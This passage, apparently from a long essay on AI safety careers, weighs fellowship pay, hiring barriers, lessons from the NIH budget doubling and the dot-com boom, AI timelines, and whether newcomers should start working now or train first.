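Fellowship pay varies widely. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. MATS pays $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. SPAR is unpaid, so its higher acceptance rate is most useful to people with another income. Among permanent jobs, technical posts usually pay better than posts in training and organising, which is one reason student organisers who could fill the training and organising posts prefer technical ones.

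Many people can't get these jobs because of where they live. Most American policy jobs require living in Washington or spending a lot of time there, and European ones are usually based in Brussels. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Nonprofits rarely require clearances, but some hold work tests in person over several days, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't take leave. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few programmes open to people worldwide are for technical applicants. A policy researcher outside the United States and Europe may therefore gain almost nothing from the growth in funding so far.

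Citizenship can also be an advantage. European citizens who know about AI safety were among the people the 38 leaders struggled to find, so a German civil servant with that knowledge might face much less competition than an American graduate with better marks.

### People changing careers

Thirteen of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had an average of 15 years' experience, called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews and a work trial. Another reached the last round and found that the interviewer didn't know what they had submitted earlier. A third was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count.

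*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a typical attempt to move into AI safety. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent about six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, taking courses and going to events. Advisers and people at a conference told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract. A reader replied that if employers were really desperate for people like her, she wouldn't have to work for months without pay. Ben West, who was trying to hire such people, shared Marais's doubts about the common advice to write in public. He would rather see evidence that applicants have succeeded at the job they want, which for a web designer is a finished website.

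Another reader asked whether the field was choosing people who could afford a long period of uncertainty instead of those who would contribute most. That seems likely whenever people normally become known through unpaid work. Marais wondered whether this might be partly appropriate, because people whose salaries depend on a few donors need to tolerate some insecurity anyway. But having savings is a poor test of that tolerance, and a parent with a mortgage may be excellent at the work.

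These accounts probably make changing careers look harder than it usually is. Most of the career changers interviewed had responded to an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, and people who found a job quickly had little reason to respond. Nobody has followed a group of experienced applicants from their first application to see how many get in. With the odds unknown, career changers can limit their risk by keeping a paid job while they apply and by asking for short paid contracts. One of Marais's readers suggested that organisations create more short assignments so that both sides could test the fit.

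## What earlier booms in science funding did for people who entered them

The boom in AI safety is too recent to show how careers started now will turn out, but some earlier booms in research funding are old enough. The best documented is at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of American biomedical research. Its budget doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, and then stopped growing.

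### The doubling of the NIH budget

Applicants' chances of winning a grant from the NIH barely improved even while its budget was growing quickly. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. The budget was 83% larger after inflation. The NIH made 47% more awards, and the average award was 23% bigger. But applications had risen by 43%, from about 24,000 to almost 35,000 a year, so the success rate only rose from 29% to 30%. AI safety fellowships may have followed the same pattern over the last two years, adding places about as fast as they gained applicants.

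Established scientists probably won most of the extra money at first, because there were no new researchers ready to compete with them. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) reports that the average age at which scientists won their first R01, the NIH's main research grant, jumped by two years. Universities meanwhile built laboratories, some with their own money, and admitted 23% more doctoral students in biomedicine. A biomedical doctorate often takes six years or more, so most of the extra students started looking for work after the funding growth had ended.

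Scientists who entered biomedical research during the NIH's funding boom faced a much harder market after it ended. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share of applications the NIH could fund fell from around 30% to the low teens, and that inflation and cuts had reduced the budget's real value by at least 25% since 2003. On average, scientists were 37 when they got their first job that could lead to a permanent university post, and almost 42 when they won their first NIH grant. Many universities had also hired people on "soft money", with salaries paid from grants, so thousands of academics were competing for their own pay as well as for research funds. Nearly all jobs at AI safety nonprofits are also paid for by grants.

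Alberts and colleagues date the start of the imbalance to about 1990, before the doubling, so the doubling wasn't the only cause. The share of NIH grant recipients aged 36 or under fell from 16% in 1980 to 3% by the time they were writing. But the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the doubling had made existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers, without any dramatic increase in good research.

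Part of the money paid for people to spend longer in temporary jobs. Hur and colleagues used surveys of 3,669 postdocs, people with doctorates in temporary research jobs, from before and during the boom. As funding grew, postdocs stayed longer but on average didn't publish more. The exception was immigrants with permanent residence, who published more without staying longer. Similarly, some people in AI safety go from one fellowship to another.

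### How a flat budget can mean fewer openings

Young scientists' prospects worsened partly for a mechanical reason. An R01 usually lasts four years, and the NIH pays each year's instalment from that year's budget. When a year begins, most of the budget is already committed, and new applicants compete for what is left:

new grants this year = this year's budget − instalments on grants from the last three years

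Larson and colleagues worked through a simplified doubling from $10 billion to $20 billion, in equal steps.

| Year | Total budget | Already committed | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1999 | $12 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2000 | $14 billion | $9.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2001 | $16 billion | $11.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
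| 2002 | $18 billion | $13.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2003 | $20 billion | $13.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2004 | $20 billion | $15.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

In 2004 the total budget is as large as ever, but new applicants get 31% less than the year before because the NIH is still paying for the many grants it made in 2003. More generally, if a funder's budget has been steady and its grants last four years, a 1% change in the budget changes the money for new grants by 4%. By this rule, the 7.8% cut Congress was planning for 2013 would have reduced the money for new grants by 31%.

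The NIH's actual figures varied less than the model's. Money for new grants rose by 31% in 1999, and in the two years after the doubling it grew by 2% and then fell by 5%. The number of R01 grants awarded in open competition fell by 20% in three years, but that alone would have cut a 30% success rate only to 24%. The rest of the fall in the success rate probably came from the growing number of applicants and from budgets that failed to keep up with inflation.

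This effect should be weaker in AI safety, where grants commonly last one to three years. With two-year grants, a 10% cut in a funder's budget would reduce its new grants by 20% rather than 40%. A foundation can avoid the problem altogether by setting aside the full cost of each grant when awarding it. Private donors can also save money in good years to spend in bad ones, whereas the NIH had to spend each year's budget within the year. In the model, the budget can still double in five years without any later fall in new grants if the first and last increases are smaller than those in between.

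Vacancies can fall sharply in a similar way, and a funder can't prevent this just by saving. In the earlier example, a field of 1,500 people that grew by 50% in a year had 900 vacancies. If it stays at 2,250 people the next year and a tenth of them leave, it has 225 vacancies. That is a fall of 75%, even though no funder has cut funding and nobody has lost a job.

The NIH case suggests that newcomers to this field depend on growth, so they could be in trouble well before a collapse in funding like FTX's, which is what people usually warn about. A year of flat funding would hardly affect existing staff, but it would affect people finishing a fellowship that year.

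### Why people kept coming

Alberts and colleagues cite the demographer Michael Teitelbaum, who observed that worse job prospects don't discourage enough new students from entering biomedicine for the market to recover. One reason they give is that the United States attracts many students from abroad, for whom even a poor American job market is better than the one at home. Another is that discovering things and improving people's health are attractive in themselves. Laboratories also rely on students and postdocs to do most of the research, so professors keep recruiting them whether or not there will be jobs for them later. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* uses Teitelbaum's term for the result, a "structural disequilibrium" between the demand for research money and its supply.

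A professor who trains ten scientists over a career needs only one successor. The other nine can stay in academic research only if it grows or someone else leaves. AI safety mentors can produce a surplus far more quickly. A mentor who takes two fellows at a time, twice a year, trains 20 people in five years. Short training usually helps newcomers, but it also means a surplus of them can appear within a year or two.

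People who want to work on AI safety are also unlikely to give up just because jobs are scarce, since most of them think the work is unusually important, so newcomers can't count on their competitors dropping out.

### The delayed supply of new workers

Freeman's *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976) examines the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972. Freeman argues that the market swings because students respond to the pay they see when they enrol, but graduate several years later along with everyone else who responded to it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, the resulting glut pushes pay down, low pay deters the next students, and a few years later engineers are scarce again.

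Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 1,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $60,000. Every extra 100 graduates lower starting pay by $4,000, and every extra $1,000 of pay persuades 20 more students to enrol on a four-year degree. Now suppose a boom makes employers willing to pay $80,000 for the same 1,000 graduates.

The extra $20,000 attracts 400 more students. Four years later, 1,400 engineers graduate and starting pay falls to $64,000, even though demand for engineers hasn't changed. At that pay, only 1,080 students enrol, and they graduate into a shortage and start on $76,800. If the boom ends before the first large group graduates, the swings are much worse.

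| Year | Graduates if the boom lasts | Starting pay | Graduates if the boom ends before year 4 | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | 1,400 | $64,000 | 1,400 | $44,000 |
| 8 | 1,080 | $76,800 | 680 | $72,800 |
| 12 | 1,336 | $66,600 | 1,256 | $49,800 |

In both versions, the students who enrol when pay is high do worse than those who enrol when it is low. But this result depends on most students being short-sighted. If they all expected the glut, fewer would enrol during the boom and there would be no glut.

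There is some evidence that students are this short-sighted. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis, extended it to 1986 and found that the model tracked engineering enrolments accurately. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) tested the idea on the NIH doubling. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1% relative to pay in other careers open to the same graduates, about 3.4% more students enrolled that year. Pay and job growth six years later, when these students would be finishing, had no detectable effect on enrolment.

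The test was weak because it had only eight yearly observations. The true value of the 3.4% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 6%, and a study this small could easily have missed some foresight among students. Students also had no good way of knowing that Congress would stop increasing the budget in 2003.

The study's other finding may be more relevant to AI safety. For each additional student the NIH supported, about one more student enrolled that year, even after allowing for changes in pay. So people came partly because someone would pay for their training. AI safety donors also pay for training directly, and more than 2,000 people will finish research fellowships this year. A generous stipend is evidence that a donor wants more trained people, but only weak evidence that employers have jobs for them.

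Training time is the biggest difference between the two fields. According to an appendix on Freeman's model in a National Academies report, a job market settles down faster when people look further ahead and can change jobs without lengthy training. An engineer who takes a three-month fellowship in early 2027 only has to guess what the job market will be like that summer. A student who starts a five-year doctorate because AI safety has money today has to guess what it will be like five years later, much as the students of 1999 did.

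The delay still matters for jobs that need experience. A three-month fellowship can't produce a research manager, so today's shortage of managers could last several years. It could also turn into a surplus if funding stops growing around the time many of today's juniors become ready to manage, though for now that seems a fairly distant worry.

### Higher pay instead of more research

Some of the money in a research boom goes to people who would have been doing the work anyway. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending is pay and the number of scientists can't rise quickly. So when the government spends more, employers have to compete for much the same people, and a significant part of the increase goes into higher salaries.

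The economist Austan Goolsbee compared federal research spending, much of which went to defence, with scientists' and engineers' pay in the Current Population Survey, a regular US government survey of households. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that between 1968 and 1994, the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills were useful for defence, rose with federal spending. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gain. This makes it less likely that the study just picked up a general rise in engineers' pay.

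Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30% to 50% too high. If the usual method suggests that a programme produced $100 million of extra research, the true figure would be roughly $67 million to $77 million. Goolsbee wrote in his summary that "a significant fraction" of the money had gone into higher salaries. Forbes ASAP went further and reported that most of it had.

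The same thing could happen in AI safety. If donors spend 50% more and average pay rises by 20%, organisations can employ only 25% more people (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Pay will probably rise most for the experienced people employers struggle to find, and least for beginners. A newcomer may therefore gain nothing from the boom at first, but quite a lot after three or four years if it lasts that long.

AI safety can recruit from outside more easily than 1970s aerospace could, because many software engineers need only months of retraining. Higher pay can therefore bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at technology companies, so it isn't wasted. But Goolsbee's result should apply almost unchanged to jobs that need years of experience in the field itself. He also found that public money raised costs for companies that received none of it. In AI safety, groups that the new donors avoid, such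 as campaigns for a pause in AI development, would likewise have to match higher salaries without receiving any of the new money.

### What a good first job is worth

Other research supports starting when good jobs are available, because a first job can affect a whole career. This effect is hard to measure because the people who get the best first jobs are usually the most able and would probably have done well anyway. Oyer (2006), in *The Macro-Foundations of Microeconomics*, avoided this problem by using the state of the economy in the year people looked for work. The study followed economists with doctorates from seven American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Chicago, who entered the job market between 1979 and 2004.

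Healthcare Economist explains the comparison by imagining two new economists with equally good dissertations, both on the edge between a good job and a bad one. One finishes in a year when universities are hiring and gets the good job, while the other finishes in a bad year. Neither chose the state of the economy, so if the luckier one still has a better job years later, the first job is probably the reason. Oyer found that first jobs do have this lasting effect. Economists with better first jobs also produced more research, so the benefit wasn't only a more impressive CV.

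The method is imperfect because some students can delay finishing until the market improves, and better-informed students may be more likely to do so. But the pattern also appears in investment banking, a very different profession. In *The Making of an Investment Banker* (2006), Oyer studied Stanford business graduates from 1960 to 1997. Those who graduated when the stock market was strong were more likely to start in investment banking, and starting there made them more likely to be working there later. Recessions also hurt graduates more generally. Altonji, Kahn and Speer found in *Cashier or Consultant?* that a large recession lowers the average American graduate's earnings by roughly 10% in the first year, and by less for people with degrees in well-paid subjects.

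A first job could easily matter as much in AI safety as it does in economics. Someone who spends two years working alongside good researchers gets training and the personal recommendations that employers trust most. However, the good years in Oyer's study were those when the same candidate could get a better job. In AI safety, funding has risen enormously, but so has the number of applicants, which may make 2026 only an average year to look for a job there.

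People who were already working in science when the NIH boom began give a better idea of how much good timing helped. Levitt (2010), in *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, traced 417 people who had started prestigious NIH fellowships between 1992 and 1994. They were looking for permanent jobs just as medical schools were expanding their staff with doctorates, whose number rose by 48% between 1993 and 2004. By 2009, 27% of the group had senior posts at research universities and 30% worked in industry. Only about one in seven had published no research since 1999.

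This supports the argument for joining before most of the money arrives, but less strongly than it seems to. An earlier NIH study found that 46% of similar fellows held senior academic posts 12 years after their doctorates. The two studies aren't fully comparable, but the boom group doesn't appear to have had better academic careers than the group before it. Companies seem to explain why the boom group did well. Between 1994 and 2008, the biomedical industry's annual research budget grew by $39.9 billion, more than twice the growth in the NIH's whole budget.

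AI safety researchers may have a similar alternative, because technology companies want people who can train, test and secure AI models. However, jobs at AI companies are least reliable as a fallback when donors' AI shares have crashed. Operations staff and accountants can work in almost any sector. Grantmakers and people who run fellowships have fewer options, so their position is closer to that of academics whose salaries depend on grants.

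### The workers who joined the dot-com boom

The strongest evidence against joining a fashionable field comes from the technology boom of the late 1990s. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2021) used linked employer-employee records to follow skilled French workers. A third of those who started work during the boom went into information and communication technology. These entrants to the sector earned 5% more at the start than similar workers in other sectors, but 6% less after fifteen years.

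If the gap changed at a steady rate, these workers earned more than the others for about seven years and less for the next eight. Over the fifteen years, they would have earned only about half a percent less in total. But they were still earning less at the end, with perhaps twenty years of work left.

In a later version of their paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray attribute the loss to skills that went out of date faster than those learned elsewhere. Job losses in the crash, lasting weakness in the sector and weaker recruits didn't explain it. Hombert and Matray also found that investors had put more money into the firms whose workers' skills would lose the most value.

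Oyer compared people who entered the same profession in better and worse years, while Hombert and Matray compared people who entered a booming sector with those who chose another one at the same time, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Oyer's study of economists is more relevant to someone who is certain to work in AI safety, and Hombert and Matray's study of French workers is more relevant to someone choosing between AI safety and medicine.

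Earnings are a poor measure of success for people who join this field to reduce a risk, and many would readily accept 6% less pay. But outdated skills also make people less useful. A researcher who spends 2027 learning to test one generation of AI models may find most of the technique obsolete by 2029, particularly if AI systems have taken over the testing. The ability to design a convincing experiment or manage a team should stay useful for longer. People considering a job at a newly funded organisation would therefore benefit from asking what previous staff learned there and how they later used it.

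## Whether to start now or train first

Many people in AI safety would tell newcomers to start now even if no new money had arrived, because they expect AI to transform the world within years. In a May 2026 interview about his new career guide, Todd said that people with no background in AI could move into the field in a couple of months. He based the urgency on forecasts rather than funding. Forecasters he rated highly gave a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research in 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance of this by the end of 2028. Anschell's advice to students, however, would make little sense without the funding.

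The two arguments rest on different facts and can lead to different conclusions. A fall in Anthropic's share price needn't change anyone's forecast of AI progress. Someone who expects AI to do most research by 2028 should care less about the cofounders' pledges, because little of that money is likely to reach organisations by then. Expecting rapid AI progress is also a much weaker reason to hurry into work on nuclear war than into work on AI.

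### How many years are left

AI timelines are estimates of how many years remain until AI can do most important human work. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should plan around a single date. He thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive before 2038 as after it. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and an 80% chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now.

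Even forecasters known for predicting that advanced AI will come soon think it could take much longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts at almost all mental work. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away. Ord told Wiblin in August that his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out it happening in nine months. Some of the evidence below on automated research is newer, so his median may have changed since.

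Ord first wrote in 2014 about when this kind of work does the most good. His main argument for waiting was that people understand distant problems poorly. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

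Other work is more valuable when done early. Correcting the field's direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Education is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. Recruiting people who then recruit others can grow a field exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for starting late, though Ord was least sure of this reason.

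Ord's essay supports training first, since it counts education as early work. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and by his median estimate it is now about 12 years away. Researchers can also run experiments on powerful AI systems, which they couldn't do in 2014, so they are less likely to spend years on the wrong problem. Both changes make direct work more attractive than it was then. As another reason not to wait, one reader added that people who plan to contribute later sometimes lose interest.

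### The break-even calculation

Suppose someone has T years left in which their work can make a difference, and training would take d of those years. Starting now gives T years of work, while training first gives T − d years of better work. Training pays if it multiplies yearly output by more than:

T ÷ (T − d)

| Training | 4 years left | 6 years left | 12 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
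| Three-month fellowship | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| One year | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Two years | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Five-year doctorate | Never pays | 6.00 | 1.71 | 1.33 |

With four years left, two years of training has to double a person's output to make up for the lost time. With twenty years left, an 11% increase is enough. For someone who works on nuclear war and expects AI to change that work little, the time left may be the rest of their career. If that is 30 years, a five-year doctorate has to raise their output by 20%.

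The multiplier has to be measured against what the person would have learned by working, and nobody has measured it for AI safety. A 20% gain compared with two years in a good job seems quite achievable, but a doubling would be hard for any course to produce.

Since nobody knows T, it is better to average over several possibilities than to pick one. If there is an even chance of having 4 or 20 years, starting now gives an average of 12 years of work. Training for two years first leaves an average of 10, so the threshold is 12/10, or 1.2. The 20-year possibility affects the result most because it contains most of the working years.

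But a year of work may do more good if AI arrives soon, since fewer people will have prepared for it. If a year of work counts three times as much in the four-year case, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 1.33 for two years of training and from 1.6 to 2.13 for a five-year doctorate.

Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 91% chance that human-level AI hadn't already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would take more than six years. A six-year delay therefore kept about 45% of a career's value (41 ÷ 91), so it was worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

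Lawsen also objected to treating a doctorate as pure delay, because doctoral students do research and some of it is important. If a student produces half as much as they would in a job, the multiplier needed to justify a five-year doctorate with 12 years left falls from 1.71 to 1.36. Lawsen thought that how well a person suits a particular doctorate usually matters more than forecasts. That seems right with 12 or 20 years left, but with six years left the same student would need a multiplier of 3.5.

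### When some years count for more

The formula counts every year equally, and a commenter under Lawsen's post thought this badly understated the case for hurrying. The field was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so the earlier a person worked, the larger their share of the total work. The commenter estimated that a year of work then could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Lawsen accepted the point but noted that people working just before powerful AI arrives will have a much better idea of what it will be like. Research leaders may also become more valuable as the field fills with juniors who need direction. And the years of work that a doctorate replaces are a person's most junior, and probably their least productive.

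The table shows what these effects do to the threshold for two years of training when ten years are left.

| Value of each year's work | Training must multiply output by |
|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 1.25 |
| Each year counts 15% less than the one before | 1.53 |
| Each year counts 10% more than the one before | 1.15 |
| Years one and two count double | 1.50 |
| Years three and four count double | 1.20 |

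The second row describes someone whose advantage as an early entrant is fading. The last two rows describe a funding peak, which favours starting now only if the peak comes during the training. Most of the Anthropic money will arrive after mid-2027 at the earliest, so someone who spends 2027 training may miss very little of it. But the boom could end before someone finishes a five-year doctorate.

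A newcomer also has to get a job, which can matter more than anything in the table. Multiplying the threshold by the chance of getting a job now and dividing by the chance after training accounts for this. If training raises the chance from 10% to 30%, the basic threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.42, so training is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the person's work. If hiring slows in the meantime and the chance drops from 40% to 20%, the threshold rises to 2.5. People with a good job offer therefore have much more reason to start now than people who would spend the same two years sending applications.

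Ord thinks people in AI safety underrate projects that take five or more years to produce results, including doctorates and major career changes. On his forecast, a five-year project keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for them. He gives his own book *The Precipice* as an example, since he nearly didn't write it for fear that AI would arrive first. But the book is only one success, and he can use it as an example only because AI didn't arrive first.

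### What AI can already do in research

Training takes longer to justify the time spent on it if AI learns the same skill in the meantime. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research judgement, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It set eight AI research problems and allowed 40 hours on one specialised chip for each. The same AI system always wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

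Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and compared AI models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average AI attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert's. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months.

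These were well-defined problems with quick, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though four problems are too few to measure the drop precisely. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from luck. They invented no new methods in the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified, but neither did the experts in theirs. The experts had to choose their experiments without AI advice, so we can't tell from the study whether an expert working with AI would beat AI alone.

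TasteVal didn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with summaries of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. They usually preferred the 2026 models' research designs but mostly thought Snyder's questions were more valuable. But the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were good, so this may be a poor test of judgement.

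In AI safety, Anthropic published a test in August that involves picking the better of two research proposals. Experienced researchers agreed with the test's answers 77% of the time and models 60%, while guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse of the political science result. Models' proposals matched the broad directions that researchers later took but fell far behind on concrete methods. *IdeaTaste* scores proposals on how closely they resemble what people went on to publish, so even a good idea would score poorly if nobody else had it.

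### Enter at once, or build judgement first?

These results may mean that junior work is disappearing. TasteVal's AI programmer did work that a research assistant might once have done, and employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within a few years. This could be a reason for newcomers to enter at once or not at all, though getting in early helps only if they soon learn to do more than routine work.

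AI's judgement is improving, which weakens the argument others make that newcomers should build judgement and experience first because these are becoming more valuable. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise 256-fold during two years of training. At the slower rate for final results, the gain would be about threefold. Neither trend is certain to continue, but spending two years learning only to design experiments looks unwise.

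Todd expects partial automation to make workers more valuable at first, and jobs to decline once AI can do nearly everything. He gives the example of American radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. Their numbers have grown and their pay is around $500,000 a year, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them. He recommends skills that AI finds hard or that make AI more useful, such as managing people, making decisions in messy situations and checking AI's work.

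Radiologists finished their training before AI could read scans, though, so their success is weak evidence about people who have yet to train. A newcomer needs somewhere to practise making decisions and someone to point out the bad ones. A supervised job provides both, so someone who is offered one should usually take it. For people without such an offer, training that includes real research or management is better than training that is mostly reading.

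### Routes for a student, a manager and an engineer

| Route | Student | Mid-career manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Short and useful, but hard to get | Usually a poor fit, since most teach research | A good test of whether research suits them |
| Job outside the field | Good if it gives early responsibility | Further years add little | Further years add little unless the work is new to them |
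| AI company | Hard to enter without experience | Possible, particularly in operations | Well paid, with access to the newest models |
| Part-time work | A course or project alongside a degree | Often the best first step | A project that employers can inspect |

A three-month fellowship takes so little time that it is worthwhile for a student on almost any forecast, but places are hard to get. A student who doesn't get one might do better in a demanding job at a startup than in a series of unpaid programmes. The case for a doctorate is less clear. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* says doctorates take 3 to 7 years and argues that AI employers care more about good work than degrees. It notes that the heads of the teams studying the inner workings of models at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree, but two exceptional people can't show how a typical applicant would fare. Lawsen advises people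 to check whether they can get the job they want without a doctorate before starting one. Leaving a doctorate early is also easier than joining one late.

A manager with ten years' experience already has most of the training they need, and usually lacks only knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours notes that such people often need to learn about the field in hours rather than weeks, because they have jobs and families. If a three-month part-time course is enough, they lose almost nothing by taking it before they resign. Students who want to become managers can take a slower route through a junior operations job, since many organisations promote their own staff. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that great junior operations staff can often take over their boss's work.

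AI companies offer engineers experience with the most advanced models, which universities struggle to provide. Engineers can later take that experience to a nonprofit, and people also move the other way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character after almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy. But a general engineering job at an AI company may speed up the technology more than it makes it safer. Anyone who takes one as training for safety work should decide beforehand when to move on, because a rising salary and unvested shares will make it harder to leave.

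### The impact sabbatical

Advisers at 80,000 Hours suggest that experienced people consider an "impact sabbatical", in which they take lower pay for a few years and then return to the private sector. If the next few years matter most, this lets people work in the field when they can do the most good, without accepting lower pay permanently. It also suits a field that relies on short grants.

The cost of moving to a nonprofit depends mainly on what the person earns now. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* suggests that a nonprofit can reasonably ask for a salary cut of up to about 50%, and notes that the best-paid people often get more from bonuses and shares than from salary. An engineer who earns $250,000 in salary and the same again in shares would lose about $1.1 million before tax over three years at a nonprofit that pays $125,000. A manager who earns $150,000 without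 a bonus and takes a 50% cut would lose $225,000 over the same period.

The engineer could instead keep the old job and donate the difference of $375,000 a year. On the earlier estimate, an average worker in the field does as much good as donating $800,000 a year, so the sabbatical does more good if the engineer would be about average. If they would be half as productive, the two options are nearly equal.

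Someone who treats a nonprofit job as a sabbatical may find it harder to return than they expect. Their old job may no longer exist if AI has taken over much of the work, and a crash in AI shares could eliminate both the nonprofit job and the chance to return. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* recommends that employers have at least two years' funding in hand and offer a role that will impress later recruiters, both of which an applicant can ask for.

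A very short sabbatical may not be worth much to the employer either. If a new manager needs six months to become fully useful, the organisation gets two and a half good years from a three-year stay but only six good months from a one-year stay. Someone who can take only one year away would probably do more good on a project with a clear end, such as setting up a hiring system, than by managing a team.
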